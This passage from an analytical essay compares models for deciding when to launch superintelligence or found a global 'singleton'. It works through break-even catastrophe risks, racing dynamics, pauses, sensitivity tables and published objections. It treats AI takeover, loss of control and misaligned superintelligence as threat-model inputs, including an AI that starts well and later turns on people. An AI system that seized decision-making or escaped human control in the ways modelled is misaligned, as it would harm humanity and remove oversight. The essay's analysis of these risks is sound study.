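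Even if safety research is productive, the founding may become more dangerous over time, because the machines are also becoming more powerful. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard rises from about 0.5% a month to 120% a month in 18 months, although safety research continues. A rate of 120% a month would make catastrophe about 70% likely within a month. Waiting makes a founding safer if people hold the machine's abilities roughly constant while they study it, but p may rise if they build the singleton with the most powerful system available at each date.

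Competition affects the rate too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety, and finds that they shift resources towards speed when the industry is split among more firms. McAleese fears that delay could also produce a "hardware overhang", in which computers become so cheap that small teams without safety staff can build a superintelligence. More dangerous competitors would then appear every year, and k could become negative.

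Bostrom expects k to change over time. Researchers can learn only so much from weaker systems, so he thinks safety will improve fastest in the weeks or months after a nearly complete system exists, when they can test the system itself. After that, progress slows because the easy improvements have been made. This suggests doing most of the waiting once the system is nearly complete.

Gan's calculations give this idea some support, but the advantage is small. If safety research becomes three times as productive as the machines improve, the best time for a 12-month pause is still at the start. If half of what researchers learn also becomes obsolete, the best time moves to the tenth month. The pause then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

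Waiting is less valuable late on because by then the existing machines are dangerous even if nobody improves them. In Gan's scenario, standing still carries a risk of about 0.2% a month at first and far more near the end. With ordinary spending on safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile after about 16 of the 18 months. The ongoing hazard m can therefore jump just as people get close to founding a singleton, and a threshold calculated from today's hazard would then be too low.

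Waiting can also reveal how dangerous the founding is. In one of Bostrom's models, the builders don't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and they test the machine as they improve it. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, which does better than any launch date chosen in advance.

### If the chance to act later disappears

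All of this assumes that a later attempt will still be possible. A rival might act first, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Suppose the opportunity disappears at a constant rate x per year, and that humanity then has a chance u of a good future anyway. Repeating Binder's derivation with this addition gives a threshold of

(m + x(1 − u))/(m + x + k).

The table uses m at 0.1% and k at 10% a year.

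| How long the opportunity lasts on average | Threshold if u is 0 | If u is 50% | If u is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 years | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 10 years | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 year | 91% | 46% | 9% |
| It is available only today | 100% | 50% | 10% |

When the opportunity lasts forever, this is Binder's rule. When it exists only today, the highest tolerable risk is the risk humanity would otherwise run. For example, if a rival would found a singleton instead, with a 10% chance of disaster and no other harm, founding one first is worth a risk of at most 10%.

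A government that regards its rival's victory as a total loss will set u at zero, even if humanity would have a 90% chance of a good future. With ten years left on average, that government would accept a 50% risk, about nine times what humanity should. Its fear of losing has a much larger effect than its fear of war in Binder's example.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result with a model of two competitors racing to deploy human-level AI. The second to finish gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe hits both, whoever caused it. Each competitor expects to suffer that harm even if it holds back, so the harm cancels out of its decision about when to deploy. Both deploy too early, even when they expect a loss. A worse catastrophe doesn't make them more careful, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy at an expected loss.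 Tan proposes making the first to deploy pay for the harm it risks, or sharing the winner's gains with the loser. In the formula above, sharing the gains would raise u for the loser.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, a self-interested state does best by pausing once the danger passes a threshold that depends on how far apart the competitors are. Tan attributes a similar disagreement with an earlier model to when the competitors make their decision. Competitors deciding whether to start a race may be able to agree on restraint, but once each assumes the other is accelerating, waiting only gives the other the prize. A government considering a singleton would need to know which of these situations it was in.

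A project with a clear lead could wait until its competitors caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. With k at 10%, waiting a year would lower a 20% risk only to 18%. At the rate Gan inferred, it would lower the risk to about 7%. After that year the choice would again be now or never, so a short lead is worth much more if safety research is fast.

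Governments could agree on a longer pause, but Bostrom warns that it might never end. People tend to put off frightening decisions, and each new group of leaders might have its own reasons for delay. Enforcing the pause everywhere would also require strong powers of inspection and control, which might lead to a global totalitarian system. A body able to stop every AI project indefinitely would already have some of the powers of a singleton. The pause itself could therefore carry part of the establishment risk p.

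## A full worked case with each input varied

Suppose people can found a singleton now or not at all, and founding it carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe. Without a singleton, they face a baseline transition risk of 10%, mainly from AI, and an ongoing hazard of 5% per century. An established singleton has a residual hazard of 0.5% per century. The comparison covers 1,000 years, and later lives count as much as earlier ones.

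These are round figures from the middle of disputed ranges. The 10% is Ord's estimate for AI. The 20% lies between that 10% and the 32.5% reached by adding Caplan's estimate for tyranny. The 5% lies between the 3.6% per century from Ord's ongoing dangers, including engineered pandemics, and the 7.4% from all his dangers except AI. The 0.5% is a guess.

In the multipolar world, humanity's chance of surviving the 1,000 years is 0.9 × 0.95^10, or 53.9%. If people attempt the founding, it is 0.8 × 0.995^10, or 76.1%. The break-even risk is

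p* = 1 − (0.9 × 0.95^10)/0.995^10 ≈ 43%.

The gamble pays by a wide margin, since its 20% risk is less than half of p*.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. Rows with an unlimited horizon have no end date at which to compare chances of survival, so they compare total years of life, discounted where the row gives a rate. The third column repeats each calculation without the baseline transition risk b.

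| Change to the central case | p* | p* if b is also zero | Does a 20% gamble pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 37% | yes |
| Ongoing hazard of 10% per century | 67% | 63% | yes |
| Ongoing hazard of 1% per century | 14% | 5% | no |
| Ongoing hazard halves every century | 15% | 5% | no |
| Residual hazard of 3% per century | 27% | 19% | yes |
| No baseline transition risk | 37% | 37% | yes |
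| Horizon of 100 years | 14% | 5% | no |
| Counting years of life within the 1,000 years, not survival to the end | 28% | 20% | yes |
| Unlimited horizon, no discounting | 91% | 90% | yes |
| Unlimited horizon, discount rate of 0.1% a year | 38% | 31% | yes |
| Unlimited horizon, discount rate of 1% a year | 14% | 4% | no |

Four changes reverse the answer, each by cutting the total danger that the singleton removes to about a tenth of its central value. If the ongoing hazard is 1% per century instead of 5%, the singleton removes only half a percentage point per century instead of four and a half. A 100-year horizon counts only one century out of ten, and a discount rate of 1% a year has nearly the same effect. If the hazard halves every century, its total equals about two centuries at the present rate, and the singleton's own hazard over ten centuries offsets half of that.

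In these four cases, the removable hazard alone would justify a risk of only 4 or 5%. The other ten percentage points come from b, the danger that founders avoid by not taking the multipolar path. A founding with a 10% risk would be worthwhile in all four cases if b is 10%, and in none if b is zero. If the founding involves the same danger from AI, b cancels, and the founders can accept only a 4 or 5% risk from everything else.

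A 20% gamble is no longer worth taking if the ongoing hazard is below about 1.7% per century instead of 5%, or if the residual hazard is above about 3.9% instead of 0.5%. The answer also reverses if the horizon is shorter than about 250 years, or if the ongoing hazard falls by more than about 30% every century. With an unlimited horizon, the discount rate has to exceed 0.37% a year to reverse the answer. No value of b can reverse it, because the gamble is worth taking even when b is zero.

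Some of these changes are well within the range of published opinion. If engineered pandemics count as a one-time danger, Ord's remaining ongoing risks total 0.32% per century, less than the singleton's 0.5%, and p* falls to 8%. If they count as an ongoing danger, p* is 34%. This disputed classification is therefore enough to decide the case.

Such tests can't show which input matters most in general, because the ranking depends on how far one moves each input. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes ranking assumptions by their effects once there are models that data can constrain, but does not rank them itself.

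### Changing two inputs together

An answer that holds when either of two inputs changes can reverse when both change. Jones (2025) checks for this in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* by changing a model's inputs one at a time and then all at once. The model gives the share of GDP that people should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI if they care only about those already alive. In the central case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best share is then 15.8% of GDP. Halving the risk lowers the share to 8.3%, and none of the single changes that Jones tried brings it below 5%.

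Jones then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the main inputs at random from ranges around their central values. The best share averaged more than 8% of GDP, but it was zero in some cases, essentially those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

An approximation in the paper explains why. Spending is worthwhile only if the product of three inputs is more than 1: the number of years available, the effectiveness of a year's GDP, and the amount people would pay to remove the risk, measured in years of GDP. In the central case, the product is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3. Halving the risk lowers it to 1.5, and cutting the effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers it to 1.2. Both changes together lower it to 0.6, so the best amount to spend is nothing.

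The singleton gamble behaves in the same way. If the ongoing hazard is 3% per century instead of 5%, p* is 30%. If the residual hazard is 2% instead of 0.5%, p* is 34%. A 20% gamble is worth taking in either case, but if both changes are right, p* is 19% and the gamble is not worth taking. The next table gives p* for more combinations.

| Ongoing hazard per century | Residual hazard 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
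|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 10% | 0.4% | below zero |
| 2% | 23% | 19% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 30% | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 5% | 43% | 40% | 34% | 27% |
| 10% | 67% | 65% | 62% | 57% |

When the two hazards are equal, the singleton removes no ongoing danger, so p* equals b, which is 10%. A 20% gamble is worth taking at every residual hazard in the table if the ongoing hazard is 5% or 10% per century, and at none of them if it is 1%. If the ongoing hazard is 2%, the gamble is worth taking only when the residual hazard is below about 0.8%. At 3%, the residual hazard must be below about 1.9%.

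### When a dangerous world also makes founding harder

Raising the ongoing hazard from 5% to 10% per century raises p* from 43% to 67%, which strengthens the case for a singleton if the establishment risk stays the same. But that risk may rise too, because governments that distrust each other enough to endanger the world are also less likely to accept a common authority and more likely to fight over who controls it.

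Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm, with an ongoing hazard of 1% per century, or dangerous, with an ongoing hazard of 10% per century. The average establishment risk is 40%. It might be 40% in both worlds, or 10% in the calm world and 70% in the dangerous one. The table gives the chance of surviving 1,000 years.

| Choice | Calm world | Dangerous world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No founding | 81.4% | 31.4% | 56.4% |
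| Founding with a 40% risk in both worlds | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Founding with a 10% risk in the calm world and 70% in the dangerous one | 85.6% | 28.5% | 57.1% |

People who must choose without knowing which world they live in can ignore the link between p and m. The establishment risk applies only if a singleton is founded, and the ongoing hazard only if one isn't, so the average for each option is the same whether or not the two are linked.

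The link between establishment risk and background danger matters a lot to people who can learn which world they are in before they decide. If the establishment risk is 40% in both worlds, they should found a singleton only in the dangerous one, which raises their overall chance of survival to 69%. If the risk is 10% in the calm world and 70% in the dangerous one, they should found a singleton only in the calm world, which raises their chance only to 58%. In the second case, danger is a reason not to gamble, because founding a singleton is most likely to fail where people need it most.

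A link between two inputs on the same path does change the average. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the rule for two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y),

where E means the average and the covariance, cov, is positive if x and y tend to be high together. Suppose founding a singleton is equally likely to be easy, with a 5% establishment risk and a 0.5% residual hazard per century, or hard, with 35% and 3%. Multiplying the average chance of a successful founding by the average chance of surviving the next 1,000 years gives 67.5%. The correct figure is 69.1%, because the worst founding and the worst singleton occur in the same world.

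The correction can also lower the estimated benefit. Thorstad points out that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the number of biological catastrophes per century separately from the number of future lives at stake. A future with more catastrophes is likely to be shorter, so multiplying the two averages overstates the benefit of preventing catastrophes.

Uncertainty about p alone is easier to handle. The chance of success falls linearly as p rises, so the average of p's possible values can replace them all, but the median can't. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an example based on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who multiplied six probabilities to get a 5% risk of catastrophe from AI. When the article's model treated each of the six as uncertain, the median result fell to about 0.75% while the average hardly moved, because there were many very low results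 and a few high ones. Using the median for p would likewise badly underestimate the danger of the founding.

### Checks for common errors

These checks catch the most common mistakes. The figures show what each mistake does to the central case.

- Put every rate in the same unit. With an unlimited horizon and a discount rate of 0.1% a year, p* is 38%. Using the yearly discount rate with hazards per century gives 90%, which looks just as plausible.
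- Count each danger at most once on each path. Adding Ord's 10% for AI to every century's hazard as well as to b raises p* from 43% to 80%. On the path with a founding, if the 20% establishment risk already includes losing control of the machine, subtracting a further 10% for AI wrongly lowers the chance of survival from 76% to 68%.
- If a rate is uncertain, average the chances of survival, not the rates. For the calm and dangerous worlds above, this gives a p* of 41%, whereas the average hazard of 5.5% gives 46%. Over 10,000 years the correct figure is 73%, and the average rate gives more than 99%.
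- Ask whether people could found the singleton later. If 50 years of research would cut the establishment risk from 20% to 5%, waiting would give an 88% chance of surviving the 1,000 years, or 79% if the whole baseline transition risk fell within the wait. Both are better than the 76% from acting now. Muñoz Morán adds that somebody else may take the same action later. If others would safely found an equally good singleton after a century, founding one now protects people only for that century, and p* is 14%.
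- Give the singleton a residual hazard above zero, and try several values. Over 1,000 years, assuming a perfect singleton raises p* only from 43% to 46%. With an unlimited horizon and no discounting, it raises p* from 91% to 100%, while a residual hazard of 3% per century lowers it to 47%. *Sensitive assumptions in longtermist modeling* explains why small errors matter so much here: the expected length of the future changes fastest when the assumed risk is low.

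## Why published comparisons disagree

Published studies differ widely on how large a one-time risk is worth taking. Some of their calculations favour accepting a 97% chance of disaster, and others favour refusing a chance of one in 10,000. The studies compare launching advanced AI with holding back, and none of them models a singleton. Growiec and Prettner come closest. They suppose that AI irreversibly takes over the world's important decisions, and they expect one system to dominate eventually because software is easy to copy and small differences in ability would compound. But the benefit they count from that system is faster economic growth, not the prevention of wars or pandemics. Bostrom considers a single dominant actor only in a footnote, where he worries that it might postpone the launch forever because no competitor would force it to decide.

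The studies are still comparable, because most weigh a one-time risk against what people lose by not taking it. They differ most in what they count as that loss. Bostrom counts the lives of people alive today, while Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, and Growiec and Prettner count economic growth. Only Binder and McAleese count the survival of humanity, which a singleton is meant to protect.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

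Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone alive today will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. His 2026 paper considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

In the simplest model, people launch at once or never. Without superintelligence, they have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. After a successful launch, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

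(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

and the break-even risk is 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, it would be 33%. Bostrom gives the first three results in the table, and the others follow from his formulas.

| Life after a successful launch | Discount rate per year | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 0 | 97% |
| 60 years | 0 | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good | 0 | 67% |
| 1,400 years | 3% | 44% |
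| 60 years | 3% | 15% |
| 1,400 years, each twice as good | 3% | 72% |
| The same, with typical aversion to risk | 3% | 61% |

Discounting has a large effect because it gives almost no weight to most of the 1,400 years, which are far in the future. Risk aversion has a smaller effect, lowering the break-even risk in the first row only from 97% to 93%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while research makes the launch safer. The table gives his best delays for two levels of initial risk.

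| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Initial risk 20%, no discounting | 20%, discounted at 3% | 50%, no discounting | 50%, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | never launch |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
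| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits occur when research is slow but still useful. One entry elsewhere in the paper's undiscounted table looks like a misprint. It gives a wait of 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, but the formula gives about 31.

With progress of 10% a year and no discounting, existing people should launch once the risk falls to about 19% under Bostrom's analysis, while humanity as a whole should wait until it falls to about 1% under Binder's rule. Binder still concludes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

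A more detailed model quantifies Bostrom's expectation that safety research will go fastest just after a complete system exists. The risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. The table gives the best pause when the system already exists, life after launch is twice as good and people are averse to risk. The discount rate is 3% except in the last row.

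| Yearly death rate before launch | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles to 5% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Falls to 0.07%, discount rate 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

Many of these pauses last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which the assumed phases end. The model therefore supports a short pause largely because it assumes that research soon slows down. Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise than fall at that time, because systems just short of superintelligence could spread biological weapons or provoke a war, while new medicines take years to reach most people.

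If people could also speed up the work before the system exists, that would often be the best plan. Suppose the system is 20 years away, research until then lowers the risk by 5% a year, and the risk today is 20%. The best plan is to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch it, 18.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that extra concern for the worst-off would usually shorten the timetable further.

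### Objections and replies

Many readers objected that existing people care about what happens after they die. One reader on the forum LessWrong compared the paper's viewpoint to that of a person willing to kill others to reach a goal. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this viewpoint all things considered, but that it might be one part of a sound morality. He added that he had examined the interests of future people in earlier papers, and that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on the comfort of present citizens. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

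The break-even risk depends heavily on how much people value humanity's later existence. Suppose each living person valued it as much as 1,400 more years of their own life, and holding back carried no risk of extinction. The break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. If they valued it ten times as much, the break-even risk would fall to 9%.

Existing people also want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom expects concern for children and concern for elderly parents to roughly cancel out, since the young gain from delay and the old from speed. Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue, which he leaves to an analysis of future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for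 living to 1,000. He is guessing about public opinion, but Bostrom's model provides no evidence about it either.

Haggstrom also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. He accuses Bostrom of arguing for speed while keeping ready the excuse that the calculations only follow one moral view to its conclusion. Bostrom does say that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but the paper's advice to move quickly is easy to quote without that warning.

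Another objection concerns a footnote where Bostrom says p could stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. A reader pointed out that the simple model would then also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may be wrong for other reasons. This defends the model as a calculation of life expectancy, but the example also shows that the model does not distinguish the death of nearly everyone from extinction. Survivors could rebuild, so a comparison of existential risks has to separate the two.

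Some readers feared outcomes worse than death, especially if powerful people made AI obey them alone and ruled everyone else forever. Others replied that machines would remove the economic reason for servitude, though not the wish to dominate. Under the formula for outcomes worse than extinction, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49% if a tenth of failed launches led to lives ten times as bad as life after success would be good.

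Superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in ordinary longevity medicine, or in freezing bodies for later revival, would justify a longer wait, but he noted that very few people choose to be frozen and that research on ageing has been slow. Even a treatment that doubled remaining life from 40 to 80 years would lower the now-or-never threshold only to 94%. Lowering it to 50% would require extending life to about 700 years. Such advances are therefore a much stronger argument for delaying a launch than for never launching.

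### Replacing individual deaths with extinction

A singleton that prevented wars and pandemics but did not slow ageing would remove a much smaller hazard than the one in Bostrom's model. The effect on p* can be calculated from the discounted formula, p* = (m − s)/(m + d). In the table, the extinction hazard falls to zero after a success.

| Hazard without the launch | Hazard after a success | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, discounted at 3% |
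|---|---|---|---|
| Individual death, 2.5% a year | 0.07% a year | 97% | 44% |
| Human extinction, 0.1% a year | 0 | 100% | 3% |
| Human extinction, 0.0032% a year (McAleese's figure) | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

At a 3% discount rate, the whole future counts for about as much as the next 33 years would without discounting. An average person is quite likely to die in that time, but humanity is very unlikely to die out. Discounting the future and counting extinction instead of individual deaths therefore lower the figure from 97% to 3% or less.

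Without discounting, a residual hazard of 0.01% a year would lower the figure in the second row from 100% to 90% and make the third gamble a mistake even if the launch could not fail. The 97% figure therefore does not apply to a singleton. It is close to the answer on a view that values all future people equally, but only by coincidence, because the two calculations count different deaths.

### Jones and the value of growth

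Jones (2024) asks how long people should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending human life. In the simple version of his model, people receive all the growth and face all the risk at the start, and survivors keep the higher consumption from then on.

Whether to run the AI for another year depends on how much a year of life is worth relative to a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000 per person, a ratio of roughly six. Another year of the AI then adds 10% of a year's consumption, while the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, so running it is worthwhile. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and life relatively more. They should stop running the AI when the ratio reaches ten, because the loss then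 equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on γ, Jones's name for the quantity that Growiec and Prettner call θ.

| γ | Best number of years to run the AI | Increase in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a 12% loss and a 10% gain, so people should never start, whatever the value of γ. The break-even danger is about 1.7% a year.

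When γ is 2, life in the United States today is worth 6 on the model's scale, and the upper limit on wellbeing is 7. So even immediate unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

Jones finds that longer lives are an important exception. They are worth much more than extra wealth because they are measured in the same units as the lives that extinction would take. Under the discounted formula, if people discount at 1% a year and AI lowers their yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, the break-even risk is 25%, even if nobody becomes richer. The value of longer lives largely explains why Jones's figures for wealth alone are so far below Bostrom's. A singleton that mainly prevents catastrophes resembles this exception because it offers survival rather than wealth.

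### Growiec and Prettner's much lower thresholds

Growiec and Prettner reach still lower figures. If AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and θ is 2, their planner accepts only a 0.001% chance of immediate extinction. That is thousands of times smaller than Jones's 4%, although the two models treat extra consumption in similar ways.

Most of the gap comes from where each comparison sets the zero point for wellbeing. Growiec and Prettner give life a value of zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and their results are consistent with initial consumption about 47,000 times that minimum. At a θ of 2, this makes a year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an average American. The next table repeats their calculation with Jones's figure of six years of consumption.

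| θ | Value of a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's model, in years of consumption | Extinction risk they would accept | Accepted risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | about 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | about 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The ratio of six is better supported than 47,000 because it is based on what people actually pay to reduce their own risk of death. But people who pay that much to protect themselves might pay far more to protect everyone at once. Growiec and Prettner make a similar argument, that humanity should fear extinction more than individuals fear death. Their thresholds are best attributed to an extreme aversion to losing any life, not to θ alone.

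They also ask how far off certain extinction would have to be for the planner to accept it in return for fast growth. With the same growth and discounting, the answer is 42 years if θ is 1, 196 years if it is 1.5 and 379 years if it is 2. A more patient planner tolerates a higher chance of immediate extinction but needs certain extinction to be further off. If θ is 1 and the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%, the tolerable chance of immediate extinction rises from 34% to 88%, because the rewards of success last longer. The earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 30 to 267 years away, because the planner gives more weight to the people who would have lived after it.

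An AI that starts well and later turns on people falls between these cases. If θ is 1.5, the planner would accept a 1.2% chance of extinction 50 years from now, compared with 0.28% today, because at a 3% discount rate a loss 50 years away counts for only 22% as much.

All these results leave out any risk of extinction in a world without an AI takeover, so the gamble can only be worthwhile if it makes life better. They therefore omit the main benefit of a singleton, which is reducing that risk.

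*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) treats extinction risk as a reason to discount the future, so a society that expects to end sooner has less reason to protect its distant future. Like the Stern Review's discount rate, this reasoning does not fit a hazard that a singleton could remove.

### Clancy and the forecasters

In a report first published in 2023 and revised in May 2024, Clancy asks whether to speed up science as a whole. Here the ongoing danger comes from going ahead, because faster science makes people healthier and richer sooner but also brings forward the jump in the risk of engineered pandemics. Without counting that danger, Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

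If the new danger could kill many people but never end civilisation, the benefits of science outweigh it as long as it adds less than about 0.15 percentage points to the annual death rate, or about 12 million extra deaths a year in today's population. Both the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply far fewer deaths.

Whether speeding up science is worthwhile is less clear once extinction is possible. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, using the experts' figures, speeding up science is a mistake if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If the expected loss is the risk multiplied by the value of the future, then using the superforecasters' figures, it would be a mistake only if the future is worth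 more than about 14,000 years of present welfare.

The break-even extinction risk therefore lies between the two groups' estimates if the future is worth between roughly 100 and 14,000 years. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year gives humanity an expected 1,000 years, which is inside that range. At one in a million a year, the expected future is a million years, and both groups' forecasts count against faster science. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but choosing between the groups doesn't change the conclusion for someone who expects a very long future.

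### Newer work and the comparison

The newest studies focus less on how much risk is acceptable and more on how to reduce it. Jones first studied how much risk to accept, then how much to spend on reducing it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes his later result as a case for spending at least 1% of GDP a year. It also notes that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Bostrom likewise thinks it far from certain that one would kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. This doesn't necessarily lower the establishment risk of a singleton, which also includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

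Gan asks whether a regulator could keep the monthly risk below about 1% without delaying any stage of AI development by more than a year. One way is to devote all computing power to safety research first, then carry out the planned development later, when the computing supply has grown and the same work takes a smaller share of it. In Gan's scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% if safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet both limits. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

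Gan does not weigh the remaining 8% against those services or against the danger of having no superintelligence. If the choice were now or never, an 8% gamble would be well worth taking for the existing people Bostrom considers, even at a 3% discount rate. But it would be a mistake for someone who uses the same rate and counts only a 0.1% annual extinction hazard.

The table sets the studies side by side. Its last column gives the input that moves each answer most.

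| Study | Decision | Hazard | Horizon | Discounting | Residual risk after success | Result | Most influential input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Launch superintelligence now, later or never | Deaths of individuals, 2.5% a year | Lives of people alive now | None to 5% a year | Death rate of 0.07% a year | Break-even risk of 97%, or 44% at a 3% discount rate | Counting individual deaths instead of extinction |
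| Jones | How long to run a risky AI that speeds up growth | 1% a year while the AI runs, none otherwise | Unlimited | Cancels out | None | Accept a total risk of 33%, 4% or 2% | How fast extra consumption loses value, if the AI is safe enough to start |
| Growiec and Prettner | Allow an AI takeover or prevent it | None without a takeover | Unlimited | 0.2% to 5% a year | None in the main case | Accept 45%, 0.28% or 0.001% | θ, together with the value of a year of life |
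| Clancy | Speed up science or not | Engineered pandemics, which faster science brings forward | Set by the value given to the long-run future | Partly included in that value | The danger continues once it begins | Worthwhile unless the extinction risk is near the experts' forecasts and the future is long | The value of the long-run future |
| Gan | How to pace AI development | Both existing models and each advance | At most 30 months | None applied to the risk | Not modelled | Risk falls from 75% to 8% | Productivity of safety research |
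| Binder, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* | When to build superintelligence | Constant extinction risk, for example 0.1% a year | Humanity's whole future | None | None | Build once the risk falls to m/(m + k), often a few percent | Ratio of the hazard to the speed of safety research |
| McAleese | When to build superintelligence | About 0.003% a year | Until superintelligence arrives | None | None | Wait about 50 years | Speed of safety research |
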